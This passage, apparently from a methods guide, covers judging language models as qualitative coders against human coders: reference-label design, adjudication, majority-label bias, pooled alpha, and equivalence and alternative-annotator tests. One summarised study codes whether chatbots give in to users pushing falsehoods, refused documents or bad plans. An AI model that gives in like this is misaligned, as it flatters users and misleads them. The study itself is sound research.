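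Readers often cannot tell which kind of benchmark a study used. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* that several evaluations of model coding do not report how the human coders trained, how they resolved disagreements, or how well they agreed before the comparison with the model.

### The credit-claiming codebook

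Preparation can greatly affect how well coders agree. Tom Hunter's 2025 study of European Council summits sorted national leaders' statements into four categories, according to whether the leader claimed credit for an outcome, shared credit with the European Union or other countries, shifted blame onto them, or simply described what happened. Hunter reported an α of 0.78 after several rounds of coder training and codebook refinement, according to Tai and Li's *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026). For a 2026 evaluation of model coding, Eddie Yang and colleagues had independent coders apply the published codebook, and α was about 0.43.

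About 60% of the statements are descriptive. If the rest were split evenly between claiming and sharing credit, an α of 0.78 would mean that two coders disagreed on about one statement in eight, and an α of 0.43 would mean that they disagreed on nearly one in three.

Tai and Li suggest that some category boundaries depend on conventions that the original coders learned in training and discussion and never fully wrote down. They also found that the published codebook, part of which they revised, gives conflicting guidance on statements that attribute something that has not happened yet, such as a prime minister saying, "We will secure this fund for our farmers." Coders who have discussed such a case are likely to agree about the next one, but someone with only the codebook has to guess.

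Unwritten conventions may not explain the whole gap. Hunter's coders were native speakers of the leaders' languages, and the 0.78 is an average across countries. According to Nakamura and colleagues, the later coders also prepared together by coding the same 20 texts and reconciling their differences, so 0.43 is not quite the agreement that the document alone produces.

Such conventions lower a model's agreement with trained coders even if it applies the written rules as well as they do. Suppose the written rules settle 80 of 100 tax passages, and conventions known only to Anna and Ben settle the other 20. Anna and Ben agree on 95% of both groups. The model also agrees with Anna on 95% of the 80, but it has to guess on the other 20 and matches her on half of them. Its overall agreement with her is 86%, nine points below the benchmark set by the two trained coders. Two human newcomers with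 only the codebook would also agree with Anna, and with each other, on 86%, so the model matches the untrained benchmark.

A model can do worse than guessing if it usually reads a category in the opposite way to the team's convention. In posts announcing an evaluation, Yang (2025) reported that models had fairly low agreement with the original labels of published studies. Without measuring how well new human coders agree with those labels on the same texts, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from rules they weren't given.

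A team deciding whether to use a model instead of another research assistant should compare it with trained coders, since the team could train the assistant. To learn whether a model applies written rules as well as a person does, the team needs coders who have seen only those rules. Writing the trained coders' conventions into the codebook narrows the gap between the two benchmarks.

Another option is to use two separate human teams. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, compare the differences between a model and research assistants with the differences between those assistants and the original study's coders. This human benchmark includes disagreement that arises when one team doesn't know the other's conventions, which agreement within a single team does not capture.

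### Agreement before and after adjudication

Adjudication can raise human–human agreement even further than training, but it is less clear what the higher figure measures. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) reports agreement at both stages. The study put 60 language models through scripted conversations in which a user insists on something false, asks for a document the model should refuse to write, or demands encouragement for a bad plan. Coders recorded whether the model held its position or gave in, and marked any of 17 codes that described how it did so, such as warning the user, naming the user's feelings or apologising.

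Parikh, who wrote the codebook, and two student assistants each applied the 17 codes to the same 50 transcripts. The assistants had the codebook, a one-page guide and about 45 minutes with Parikh on a worked example. The three coders' α was 0.46, and pairwise values ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with one another at 0.66 on the same transcripts.

Parikh then adjudicated all three sets of human labels where they differed from the models', using one written set of rules, and accepted 113 marks and rejected 73. The α among the human labels rose to 0.79, but Parikh writes that this figure "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings". The models also influenced the result, since three or more of them had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. Afterwards, Parikh's labels matched the models' majority at 0.83, which the paper describes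 as partly circular.

The rulings may still have corrected oversights, since a coder with 17 codes to remember can easily forget one. Among 47 of the transcripts, Parikh originally marked only 3 as cases where the model held firm and warned the user, while the students marked 12 and 11. Adjudication raised Parikh's agreement on that code with a student who had never seen the models' labels from κ = 0.26 to κ = 0.80. This was one of the two codes Parikh added most often, so agreement on the other codes probably improved less.

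For the same code, model–human agreement varied widely depending on the human coder. Before adjudication, the models' consensus agreed with one student at a κ of 0.80, with the other student at 0.38, and with Parikh at 0.34. A study with a single human coder could have reported any of these three values as its model–human agreement. The intervals are wide because there were only fifty transcripts, but the first student's interval (0.59 to 0.95) barely overlaps Parikh's (0.08 to 0.60).

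The relevant benchmark for comparing models with individual people is 0.46. If a model agreed with the students at 0.60, the same labels would put it well above 0.46 and well below 0.79.

### One coder's label and the majority's

Consensus labels can mislead even when every coder works independently and nobody edits anything. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question about each passage, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of passages.

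If three coders each label 85% of passages correctly and make errors independently, their majority label is correct on 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9% of passages. The majority label is more accurate than any one coder because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same passage.

A model that is also right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the human coders', matches any one person on 74.5% of passages, as another person would. It matches the majority label on 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 80.7%. A paper that compared this figure with the human–human 74.5% would make the model look six points better than people, although it is only as accurate as each of them. If yes and no are equally common, κ is 0.49 against one person and 0.61 against the majority label, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

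The error can also favour the human coders. If the researcher scores Anna against a majority that includes her own vote, she matches it on 87.3% of passages, because she differs from the majority only when the other two coders agree with each other and not with her. The model, which has no vote, still matches the majority on 80.7%.

Leaving out passages on which people disagreed has a similar effect to using a majority. When two of the coders agree, they are right 97% of the time, so the model matches them on 82.9% of those passages. Gilardi and colleagues used this kind of reference to compare ChatGPT with crowd workers. The effect is probably larger in real data, because texts on which two people agree also tend to be easier.

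| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 74.5% |
| Model right 85% of the time, with one person | 74.5% |
| Model right 85% of the time, with the majority of three | 80.7% |
| Model right 85% of the time, where two people agree | 82.9% |
| One person with a majority that includes their own vote | 87.3% |
| Model right 95% of the time, with one person | 81.5% |
| Model right 95% of the time, with the majority of three | 89.5% |

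### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. In the second-to-last row of the table, a model that is right 95% of the time matches a single person on 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of passages, seven points above the human–human figure. Agreement is higher because a very accurate model adds fewer mistakes to the comparison than a second person would, so most of the remaining disagreements come from the first person's mistakes.

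More generally, let p be the probability that each person is right and q the probability that the model is right. Model–human agreement minus human–human agreement is then

(q − p)(2p − 1)

Model–human agreement exceeds human–human agreement whenever the model is more accurate than the people and the people are better than chance. The ceiling on model–human agreement is therefore higher than human–human agreement. A perfect model would match each person on 85% of passages, since that is how often each person is right. If yes and no are equally common, the ceiling for κ is the square root of the human–human κ, here √0.49 = 0.70.

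In real coding, model–human agreement sometimes exceeds human–human agreement, its supposed limit. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, had two people and a model code the same 88 papers. When coding which of 22 problems a paper addressed, the two people agreed on 65.9% of papers (κ = 0.62), while the model agreed with one of them on 67.0% (κ = 0.64) and with the other on 81.8% (κ = 0.80). The model did not exceed the human–human κ of 0.68 on a second question, about the paper's research posture, which had three possible answers. Its κ was 0.59 with one person and 0.68 with the other.

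The three agreement figures for the 22 problems fit two explanations equally well. The first is that the coders differ in accuracy. If errors are independent and two coders who are both wrong almost never choose the same wrong category, each agreement figure is the product of two accuracies, and solving the three equations gives about 91% for the model, 90% for the first person and 73% for the second. The second explanation is that the model and the first person share a way of reading the categories that the second person does not, in which case the model's high agreement is no evidence that it is more accurate.

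When a coding task has a factual answer, that answer can show which coders are right. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used such a task, identifying a politician's party from social media messages. GPT-4, now long outdated, was right more often than the human coders. Concepts such as emotive rhetoric or credit-claiming have no recorded answer to check against.

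The argument against a ceiling also assumes that every passage has a right answer. Suppose that all careful readers code 80 of 100 passages alike. On the other 20, 70% of readers say yes and 30% say no, and neither reading is a mistake. Two randomly chosen readers would agree on 58% of the contested passages and 91.6% of all passages. A model that always gives the more common reading would match a randomly chosen reader on 70% of the contested passages and 94% of all passages. The model's agreement is higher even though no reader made a mistake. If readers were evenly divided on the contested passages, both overall figures would be 90%, and human–human agreement would be the ceiling.

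Errors that people share have the opposite effect. Suppose that in 10 of 100 passages the only tax mentioned is a social security contribution. The codebook counts these contributions as taxes, but Anna and Ben both ignore them. On the other 90 passages, each makes independent mistakes 5% of the time. They agree on all of the first 10 passages and on 90.5% of the rest, or about 91% overall. A perfect model matches Anna on none of the first 10 and on 95% of the rest, or 85.5% overall. It scores below the human benchmark because it codes the 10 passages correctly, and a model that ignored social security contributions as Anna and Ben do would score higher.

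Human–human agreement is still a sensible minimum, since it is roughly what another coder of the same kind would achieve. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping models that agree with people substantially less than people agree with each other, because the disagreements may come from limited ability rather than ambiguous texts. The recommendation is safest when people are unlikely to make the same mistakes as each other. Where a category is contested, human–human agreement is also close to the best that any coder could achieve, so it makes little sense to keep changing a prompt to get much higher agreement.

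### Keeping human labels independent of the model

All of these comparisons assume that people coded the text independently of the model. If they saw its labels first, or asked a chatbot for help, part of their agreement with the model comes from its own output.

Such contamination can raise model–human agreement more than human–human agreement. Suppose two coders, Anna and Ben, and a model are each right 85% of the time, and any two of them agree on 74.5% of passages without copying. If Anna and Ben each copy the model's answer on a separately chosen random 20% of passages, each agrees with the model on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.745 = 79.6%. They agree with each other on only 75.5%, because they rarely copy on the same passage. The model now seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although its labels have not changed. If both copy on the same passages, perhaps the hardest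 ones, human–human agreement also rises to 79.6% and the codebook looks more reliable than it is.

Researchers guard against this in several ways. The two people who coded papers for *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* could not see the model's labels or each other's. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their online crowd workers and added checks for bots, to make it harder to pass the texts to a chatbot, though workers could still photograph the screen. The coders who produced Marston and colleagues' reference labels did not help develop the prompts, so their knowledge of those labels did not influence the model's instructions.

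A model can also influence the benchmark after people have finished coding. In Parikh's study, the students never saw the models' labels, but the models' disagreements determined which human labels were reviewed. A mistake that the people and the models all made would therefore have been missed. An adjudicator can reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of passages that everyone agreed on, and by ruling on each passage without knowing which label came from a model.

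The codebook may also affect how models compare with people. Nakamura and colleagues drafted much of theirs with the help of GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models they tested, and checked the drafts against the published articles. The people and the models worked from the same text, so no labels passed between them, but a model may find its own wording easier to apply than a person does. The main findings held when they repeated the analysis on three papers with their original, more detailed codebooks.

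## Comparing model–human with human–human agreement

Suppose a third coder, Carla, joins Anna and Ben, and all three code the same passages for mentions of taxes. Any two of them disagree on 20% of passages. A model also codes the passages and disagrees with each person on 30%. If yes and no are equally common, chance disagreement is 50%, so α is 1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.60 between two people and 0.40 between the model and a person. A good comparison should show this whole gap, but one common design shows only half of it.

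### A table of every pair

The most direct design computes agreement separately for each pair of coders.

| | Ben | Carla | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Ben | | 80% | 70% |
| Carla | | | 70% |

The human–human figures average 80% and the model–human figures 70%. Researchers often compare only such averages. For example, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with a model 95.7% of the time.

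The full table is more informative, because a model can agree well with one person and badly with another. In *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, a model and human raters scored counselling sessions in Kenya. On thoroughness, the model's agreement was 0.626 with one rater and 0.360 with the other, measured by AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. Human–human agreement on the study's six scales ranged from 0.42 to 0.60, so the model was above that range with one rater and below it with the other. The average of the two model–human values, 0.493, is within the human range and would hide this difference.

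*Applying language models for suicide prevention* reports agreement for all six pairs among two people and two now-outdated chatbots that rated news articles. The intraclass correlation was 0.92 between the people, 0.73 to 0.87 between a chatbot and a person, and 0.68 between the chatbots. Reporting every pair shows that the chatbots differed from each other as well as from the people.

### Leaving out one person

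Another design treats the model and one person as candidates for the same job.

1. Set Anna's labels aside.
2. Measure how well Anna agrees with Ben and Carla, and how well the model agrees with Ben and Carla.
3. Repeat with Ben set aside, then Carla, and average the results.

For the tax passages this again gives 80% and 70%. This design makes consensus labels safe to use because the researcher scores Anna and the model against the same label, and Anna has no vote in it. A majority label usually makes a model look better than it is. Suppose the coders' errors are independent, and Ben and Carla agree on 80 of 100 passages. Anna gives the same label as they do on 70 of those 80, and the model does so on 60.

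Nakamura and colleagues use the design to separate texts on which the other two people agree from those on which they differ, then measure the model's agreement with the left-out person on each kind. The alternative annotator test adds a significance test for each person and a rule for deciding whether the model passes.

### Adding the model to the pool

Many researchers instead compute one α for the people alone and another after adding the model. Anna, Ben, Carla and the model form six pairs. The three human pairs disagree on 20% of passages and the three pairs that include the model disagree on 30%, so the average is 25%. Adding the model therefore lowers α from 0.60 to 0.50. This drop understates how much less the model agrees with people than they agree with each other, because α between the model and any one person is only 0.40. If errors are independent, the model disagrees with all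 three people on 17% of passages, compared with 8% for a fourth person as accurate as the others.

The larger the pool, the more it hides. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, derive a formula for a panel of k coders that includes one model:

pooled disagreement = human–human disagreement + (2 / k) × (model–human disagreement − human–human disagreement)

In a panel of k coders, counting the model, the share of pairs that include the model is 2 / k. This is one half for a panel of four. If the model joins ten people, the share is 2 / 11, pooled disagreement is 21.8%, and α is 0.56. Multiplying the change in pooled disagreement from adding the model by k / 2 gives the difference between model–human and human–human disagreement.

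Some researchers replace a person with the model instead of adding the model to the panel. In a panel of three, the model is then in two of the three pairs, and α falls to 0.47. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay scoring, replaces each human rater in turn and, if α does not fall, takes this as a sign that the model can substitute for a person. By this rule, a model as good as the human raters would fail about half the time, and a weak model could pass by chance on a small sample.

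The same study also examines replacing two raters at once, which needs care. If one model's labels replaced both Ben's and Carla's, those two sets of labels would match perfectly, so average disagreement would be (0 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 20% and α would be 0.60, the same as for the three people.

### Testing the difference

The researcher needs an interval for the difference between human–human and model–human agreement, which a paired bootstrap provides. The researcher resamples passages as in the bootstrap for a single coefficient, but computes both agreement figures on every draw and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

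Model–human and human–human agreement have to be measured on the same sample of passages, because the model and human coders tend to disagree on the passages that human coders disagree on among themselves. A sample with many hard passages lowers both figures, and part of that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

With 100 tax passages and independent errors, the 95% interval is about 74% to 86% for human–human agreement and 63% to 77% for model–human agreement. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, about 2 to 18 points, excludes zero. Overlap is a poor test of whether two figures differ because, when they are independent and have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times that needed for statistical significance.

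A non-significant difference doesn't show that the model is as good as a person either. With only 25 passages, the interval for the same model would run from 27 points worse than a person to 7 points better. The researcher would find no significant difference because the sample would be too small to detect a ten-point gap.

### Equivalence, non-inferiority and the margin

To support a claim that a model is as good as a person, a researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the study. A non-inferiority test checks whether the model falls short of people by less than the margin. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual equivalence test, two one-sided tests (TOST), is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin at both ends, while non-inferiority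 requires this only of the lower end.

With a margin of five percentage points, the results could look like this.

| 90% interval for model–human minus human–human | Ordinary test | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | No significant difference | Yes | Yes |
| −12 to +4 | No significant difference | No | No |
| −4 to −1 | Model lower | Yes | Yes |
| +2 to +9 | Model higher | Yes | No |

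Omar and colleagues prefer non-inferiority tests for deciding whether to replace human coders, because model labels are cheap and higher agreement is no reason to reject a model. They recommend equivalence tests when a study is about differences between human coders, since a model that makes the labels more uniform would hide those differences. In their simulations, a model more accurate than human coders passed the non-inferiority test in 98% of runs, but passed an equivalence test with the same margin in only 3%.

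Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the model passes. One way to choose it is to judge how large an error would matter. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, used a 3-degree margin that the researchers had agreed on beforehand.

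In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) derive the margin from human coders instead. Two separate groups of people code the same items, and the margin is a fraction, such as one half, of the difference between the groups' αs. This ties the margin to differences that researchers already accept between people. But the difference between two groups is itself noisy, and if the two αs were identical, the margin would be zero and no model could pass.

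Omar and colleagues set the margin at 10% of human disagreement, measured as 1 − α, for panels of three in which the model replaces one person. For Anna, Ben and Carla, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04. Because the model is in two of the three pairs in each panel, it can disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other and stay within the margin. Here, people disagree with each other on 20% of passages, so the model can disagree with them on up to 23%. The tax model disagrees on 30%, which is well outside the margin.

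This margin widens as human agreement falls. When human α was below 0.05 in the simulations, even random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human α is below 0.2.

### An equivalence test on mixed pools

He and his colleagues applied their test to 100 films that users of a film website had rated from 1 to 5, and to 100 statements about COVID-19 that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale. GPT-4o mini, now outdated, rated the same items. The researchers replaced each person in the group in turn with the model, recomputed α each time, and averaged the results. They repeated this on 300 bootstrap samples of 40 items each. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels. The model passes if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05.

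| | Films | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| α, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test for films but failed it for statements, although replacing a person with the model barely changed α in either case. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the small margin and greater variability, and conclude that a model can replace people more easily in rating films than in checking facts.

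The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In a group of 43, one coder has so little influence that even random labels lowered α by just 0.008, and they came closer to passing than the model did. The p-values also depend on how many bootstrap samples the researchers draw, because the formula counts each sample as a new observation. For films, the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose, although nobody had rated more films. Human agreement was also very low in both groups, so a model could match it without being very reliable.

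### Agreement on translation quality

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) repeatedly tested the difference between model–human and human–human agreement. People and four models judged translations under two schemes. In the first, they marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. In the second, they classified every error by type and severity, and a formula converted the errors into a score, counting a major error five times as much as a minor one.

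The researchers replaced each round of human labels in turn with the model's labels and computed α. They then ran a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws of source texts, using each draw to compute α both with the model's labels and with human labels only. With 70 comparisons, three or four would be significant by chance even if no real differences existed. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%.

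| Number of comparisons | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores: human–human higher | 20 | 32 | 28 | 23 |
| Direct scores: model–human higher | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Direct scores: no significant difference | 16 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Error-based scores: human–human higher | 7 | 11 | 55 | 18 |
| Error-based scores: model–human higher | 25 | 25 | 3 | 10 |
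| Error-based scores: no significant difference | 38 | 34 | 12 | 42 |

For direct scores, human–human agreement was significantly higher in 103 of 176 comparisons, and model–human agreement was significantly higher in 20. The error-based results were more mixed. Gemini and GPT-OSS did better mostly in translation between two languages other than English, where human–human agreement was especially low. Nearly all the α values in the study, human or model, were below 0.667, so a model could exceed the human figure without being reliable.

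The models failed most clearly on translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions were to give a translation in the wrong variety a zero. The human raters did so, and the α among them was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores, and the α between models and humans was negative.

Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS, so the results may understate what these models can do. They also acknowledge that they did not test for equivalence. The comparisons with no significant difference therefore don't show that the models matched people.

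### Why both figures should come from the same texts

Almaghout and colleagues computed both figures on the same texts, but many projects have far more texts coded by one person than by two. Researchers on these projects may be tempted to compute human–human agreement on the smaller set and model–human agreement on the larger one.

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) compared model–human with human–human agreement on car advertisements. Given a phrase from an advert, coders chose the matching features from a list of about 16. The researchers measured human–human agreement on 108 tasks that more than one person had coded, and agreement between people and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 1,301 tasks.

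| | Human–human (108 tasks) | Model–human (1,301 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical choices | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.641 (0.549 to 0.725) | 0.682 (0.653 to 0.708) |
| Krippendorff's α for sets | 0.556 (0.463 to 0.642) | 0.679 (0.653 to 0.706) |

The model looks better on every measure, but Ventirozos and colleagues point out that the samples differ. They claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human coder, and even this assumes that the two sets of tasks are about equally hard.

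The model made the identical choice less often when the human coder had chosen more features. The rate was 82% for no features, 74% for one, 34% for two or three, and 14% for four or more. The easier tasks, those with no features or one, made up 78% of the 1,301. If they had made up only half, the model's overall rate would have been roughly 50% to 55%, about the same as the human–human rate. A difference in the mix of tasks could therefore explain the whole gap in identical choices.

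The researchers had also tuned the model's prompt on the same 1,301 tasks, which may have raised its agreement. The model later coded all 5,440 tasks in the project, so they could have computed model–human agreement on the 108 tasks alone.

The small set also limits precision. If the two samples were comparable, the difference in κ would be 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.13. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 108 tasks, so coding more texts with the model would hardly narrow the interval. A better plan is to randomly choose texts for double coding and compute both figures on them.

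### How many doubly coded texts a margin needs

The number of texts needed depends mainly on the margin. The table shows approximately how many are needed for the model to pass 80% of the time, using one-sided tests at the 5% level. The figures are for a yes-or-no category, people who agree on 80% of texts, independent errors, and a model exactly as accurate as a person.

| Margin | Two people, non-inferiority | Two people, equivalence | Three people, non-inferiority | Three people, equivalence |
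|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 130 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 points | 370 | 510 | 260 | 370 |
| 3 points | 1,030 | 1,430 | 730 | 1,020 |

If yes and no are equally common, a margin of five percentage points of agreement equals 0.10 on α. Adding a third coder reduces the number of texts needed but not the total human coding, since 260 texts coded by three people take slightly more work than 370 coded by two.

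Published recommendations are often lower. Omar and colleagues suggest that about 100 texts are often enough to show non-inferiority. In their simulations with four categories, a model more accurate than people passed in 88% of runs with 100 texts and 98% with 200. With two categories, it passed in 82% of runs with 200 texts. A model only as accurate as people would pass less often. Equivalence was much harder to show, even with a slightly wider margin. A model exactly as accurate as people passed in 7% of runs with 100 texts and 52% with 300.

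He and colleagues recommend at least 80 items, based on a formula for estimating a single α that doesn't include the margin. They also enter the confidence level, 0.95, where such formulas normally use a z-value. With 1.645, the z-value for one-sided 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 240 items.

Rare categories need even larger samples. Nakamura and colleagues warn that when few of 100 texts have positive labels, changing a single label can shift α dramatically. In the earlier inheritance tax example, Anna and Ben agreed on two mentions among 100 passages, and κ was 0.23. If Ben had marked one more of the passages Anna marked, κ would have been 0.35.

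## The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding, after human coders have labelled a sample, whether to use a model for the remaining texts instead of hiring another person. The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have each coded the same texts, and Calderon et al. consider 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts enough in most cases.

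### How the test works

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the model.

1. Set Anna's labels aside. For each text, give Anna and the model an alignment score, which is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label.
2. Find the share of texts on which the model's score is at least as high as Anna's. This is the model's advantage probability. Anna's advantage probability is the share on which her score is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
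3. Subtract the model's advantage probability from Anna's. Use a paired t-test to check whether the difference is significantly smaller than ε, an allowance for the model's lower cost. If it is, the model "wins" against Anna.
4. Repeat with Ben and then Carla left out, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of people against whom the model wins. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

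For ratings, the alignment score is the negative of the root-mean-square distance from the other people's ratings, so higher is better. Suppose Ben scores a student's goal 1 and Carla scores it 2. A model that scores it 1 has a distance of √((0² + 1²) / 2) = 0.71, and Anna, who scores it 0, has a distance of √((1² + 2²) / 2) = 1.58, so the model does better on this text.

For the t-test, each text gets a value d of 1 if the person is better, −1 if the model is better and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the mean of these values, s as their standard deviation and n as the number of texts,

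t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A large negative t favours the model. With fewer than 30 texts, the t-test may be unreliable, so Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It allows for tests that depend on each other, as these do because Anna's labels are also part of the reference for Ben and Carla. With three people, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win, and so does every smaller one.

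### A worked example

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and a model each code whether 100 passages mention taxes. With three people and a yes-or-no question, a person does better than the model only on passages where the model disagrees with all three people. The model does better than a person only on passages where that person disagrees with the model and the other two people. All other passages are ties. The model disagrees with all three others on 12 passages, Anna on 8, Ben on 11 and Carla on 3.

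| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person better | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Model better | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Ties | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| Person's advantage probability | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Model's advantage probability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| t with ε = 0.15 | −2.46 | −2.91 | −1.58 |
| p with ε = 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| t with ε = 0 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 2.38 |

For Anna, d̄ is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 and s is 0.448, so t is (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.0448 = −2.46. The p-values for Ben and Anna meet their thresholds, but Carla's does not. The winning rate is 2/3, so the model passes.

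The model passes even though it did slightly worse than Anna and Ben and clearly worse than Carla. With ε = 0, it wins against none of them. The procedure is therefore a non-inferiority test with ε as its margin. Omar and colleagues, a team that includes Calderon, Reichart and Dror, describe it the same way. A "win" against Anna means that the model falls short of her by less than ε, not that it codes better.

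In this yes-or-no case, the difference d̄ is Anna's percent agreement with Ben and Carla minus the model's. Setting the margin ε to 0.15 therefore lets the model agree with people up to 15 percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

### The average advantage probability

The winning rate is a poor measure for ranking models because it depends on ε, counts narrow and large wins equally, and with three people can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues therefore also define the average advantage probability (ρ), the mean of the model's advantage probabilities against each person. They interpret it as the probability that the model's label is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen person.

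In the worked example, ρ is 0.88, and most of that comes from ties. On average, the model did better than a person on 7 passages in 100, worse on 12, and tied on the other 81. The people's own advantage probabilities average 0.93, so the model is slightly behind, which a reader couldn't tell from ρ alone.

### The original experiment

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets with six now-outdated models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. They set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt gave instructions but no worked examples. Only four of the models could process images.

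| Data set | Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Choose the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Judge replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled coders | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
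| CEBaB-A | Code opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries of news articles | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled coders | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer star ratings from restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled coders | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
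| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in free text | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

The overall result for a data set can hide large differences between the questions within it. On skin lesions, all four models passed for the number of colours and the presence of a bluish glow, but none passed for irregular borders. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance, while none passed for fluency. Researchers coding several categories should therefore test each one separately.

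No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompting method, but failing a non-inferiority test on data this limited doesn't show that a model is worse than an expert. Most conversations had only two judges, so the reference was usually one person's opinion, and each expert had judged only about 82 pairs. GPT-4o matched the majority judgement 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time.

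Calderon and colleagues also compared four prompting methods on five of the data sets, repeatedly sampling 100 texts and three annotators. Adding four examples with their majority labels to the prompt helped most on SummEval, where the average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and from 0 to 0.59 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models seem to have learned from the examples how people used the scale. Experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, while GPT-4o mini gave it to 31% without examples and 84% with them. On LGBTeen, however, GPT-4o's winning rate fell from 0.55 to 0.03 when examples were added. Asking models to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases, and combining the answers of several models and prompts did no better than a single prompt with four examples.

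The number of texts strongly affected the winning rate, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that a model is within the margin. With ε = 0.2, the best model usually began to pass with fewer than 100 texts, and in half the data sets with fewer than 50. With ε = 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and on LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval no sample size was enough. The average advantage probability becomes more precise with more texts but does not rise.

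If a model is exactly as good as a person and the two tie on 80% of texts, the test needs about 30 texts to give the model an 80% chance of winning at ε = 0.2, and about 125 at ε = 0.1. These figures don't include the correction for comparing the model with several people.

### Uses in 2026

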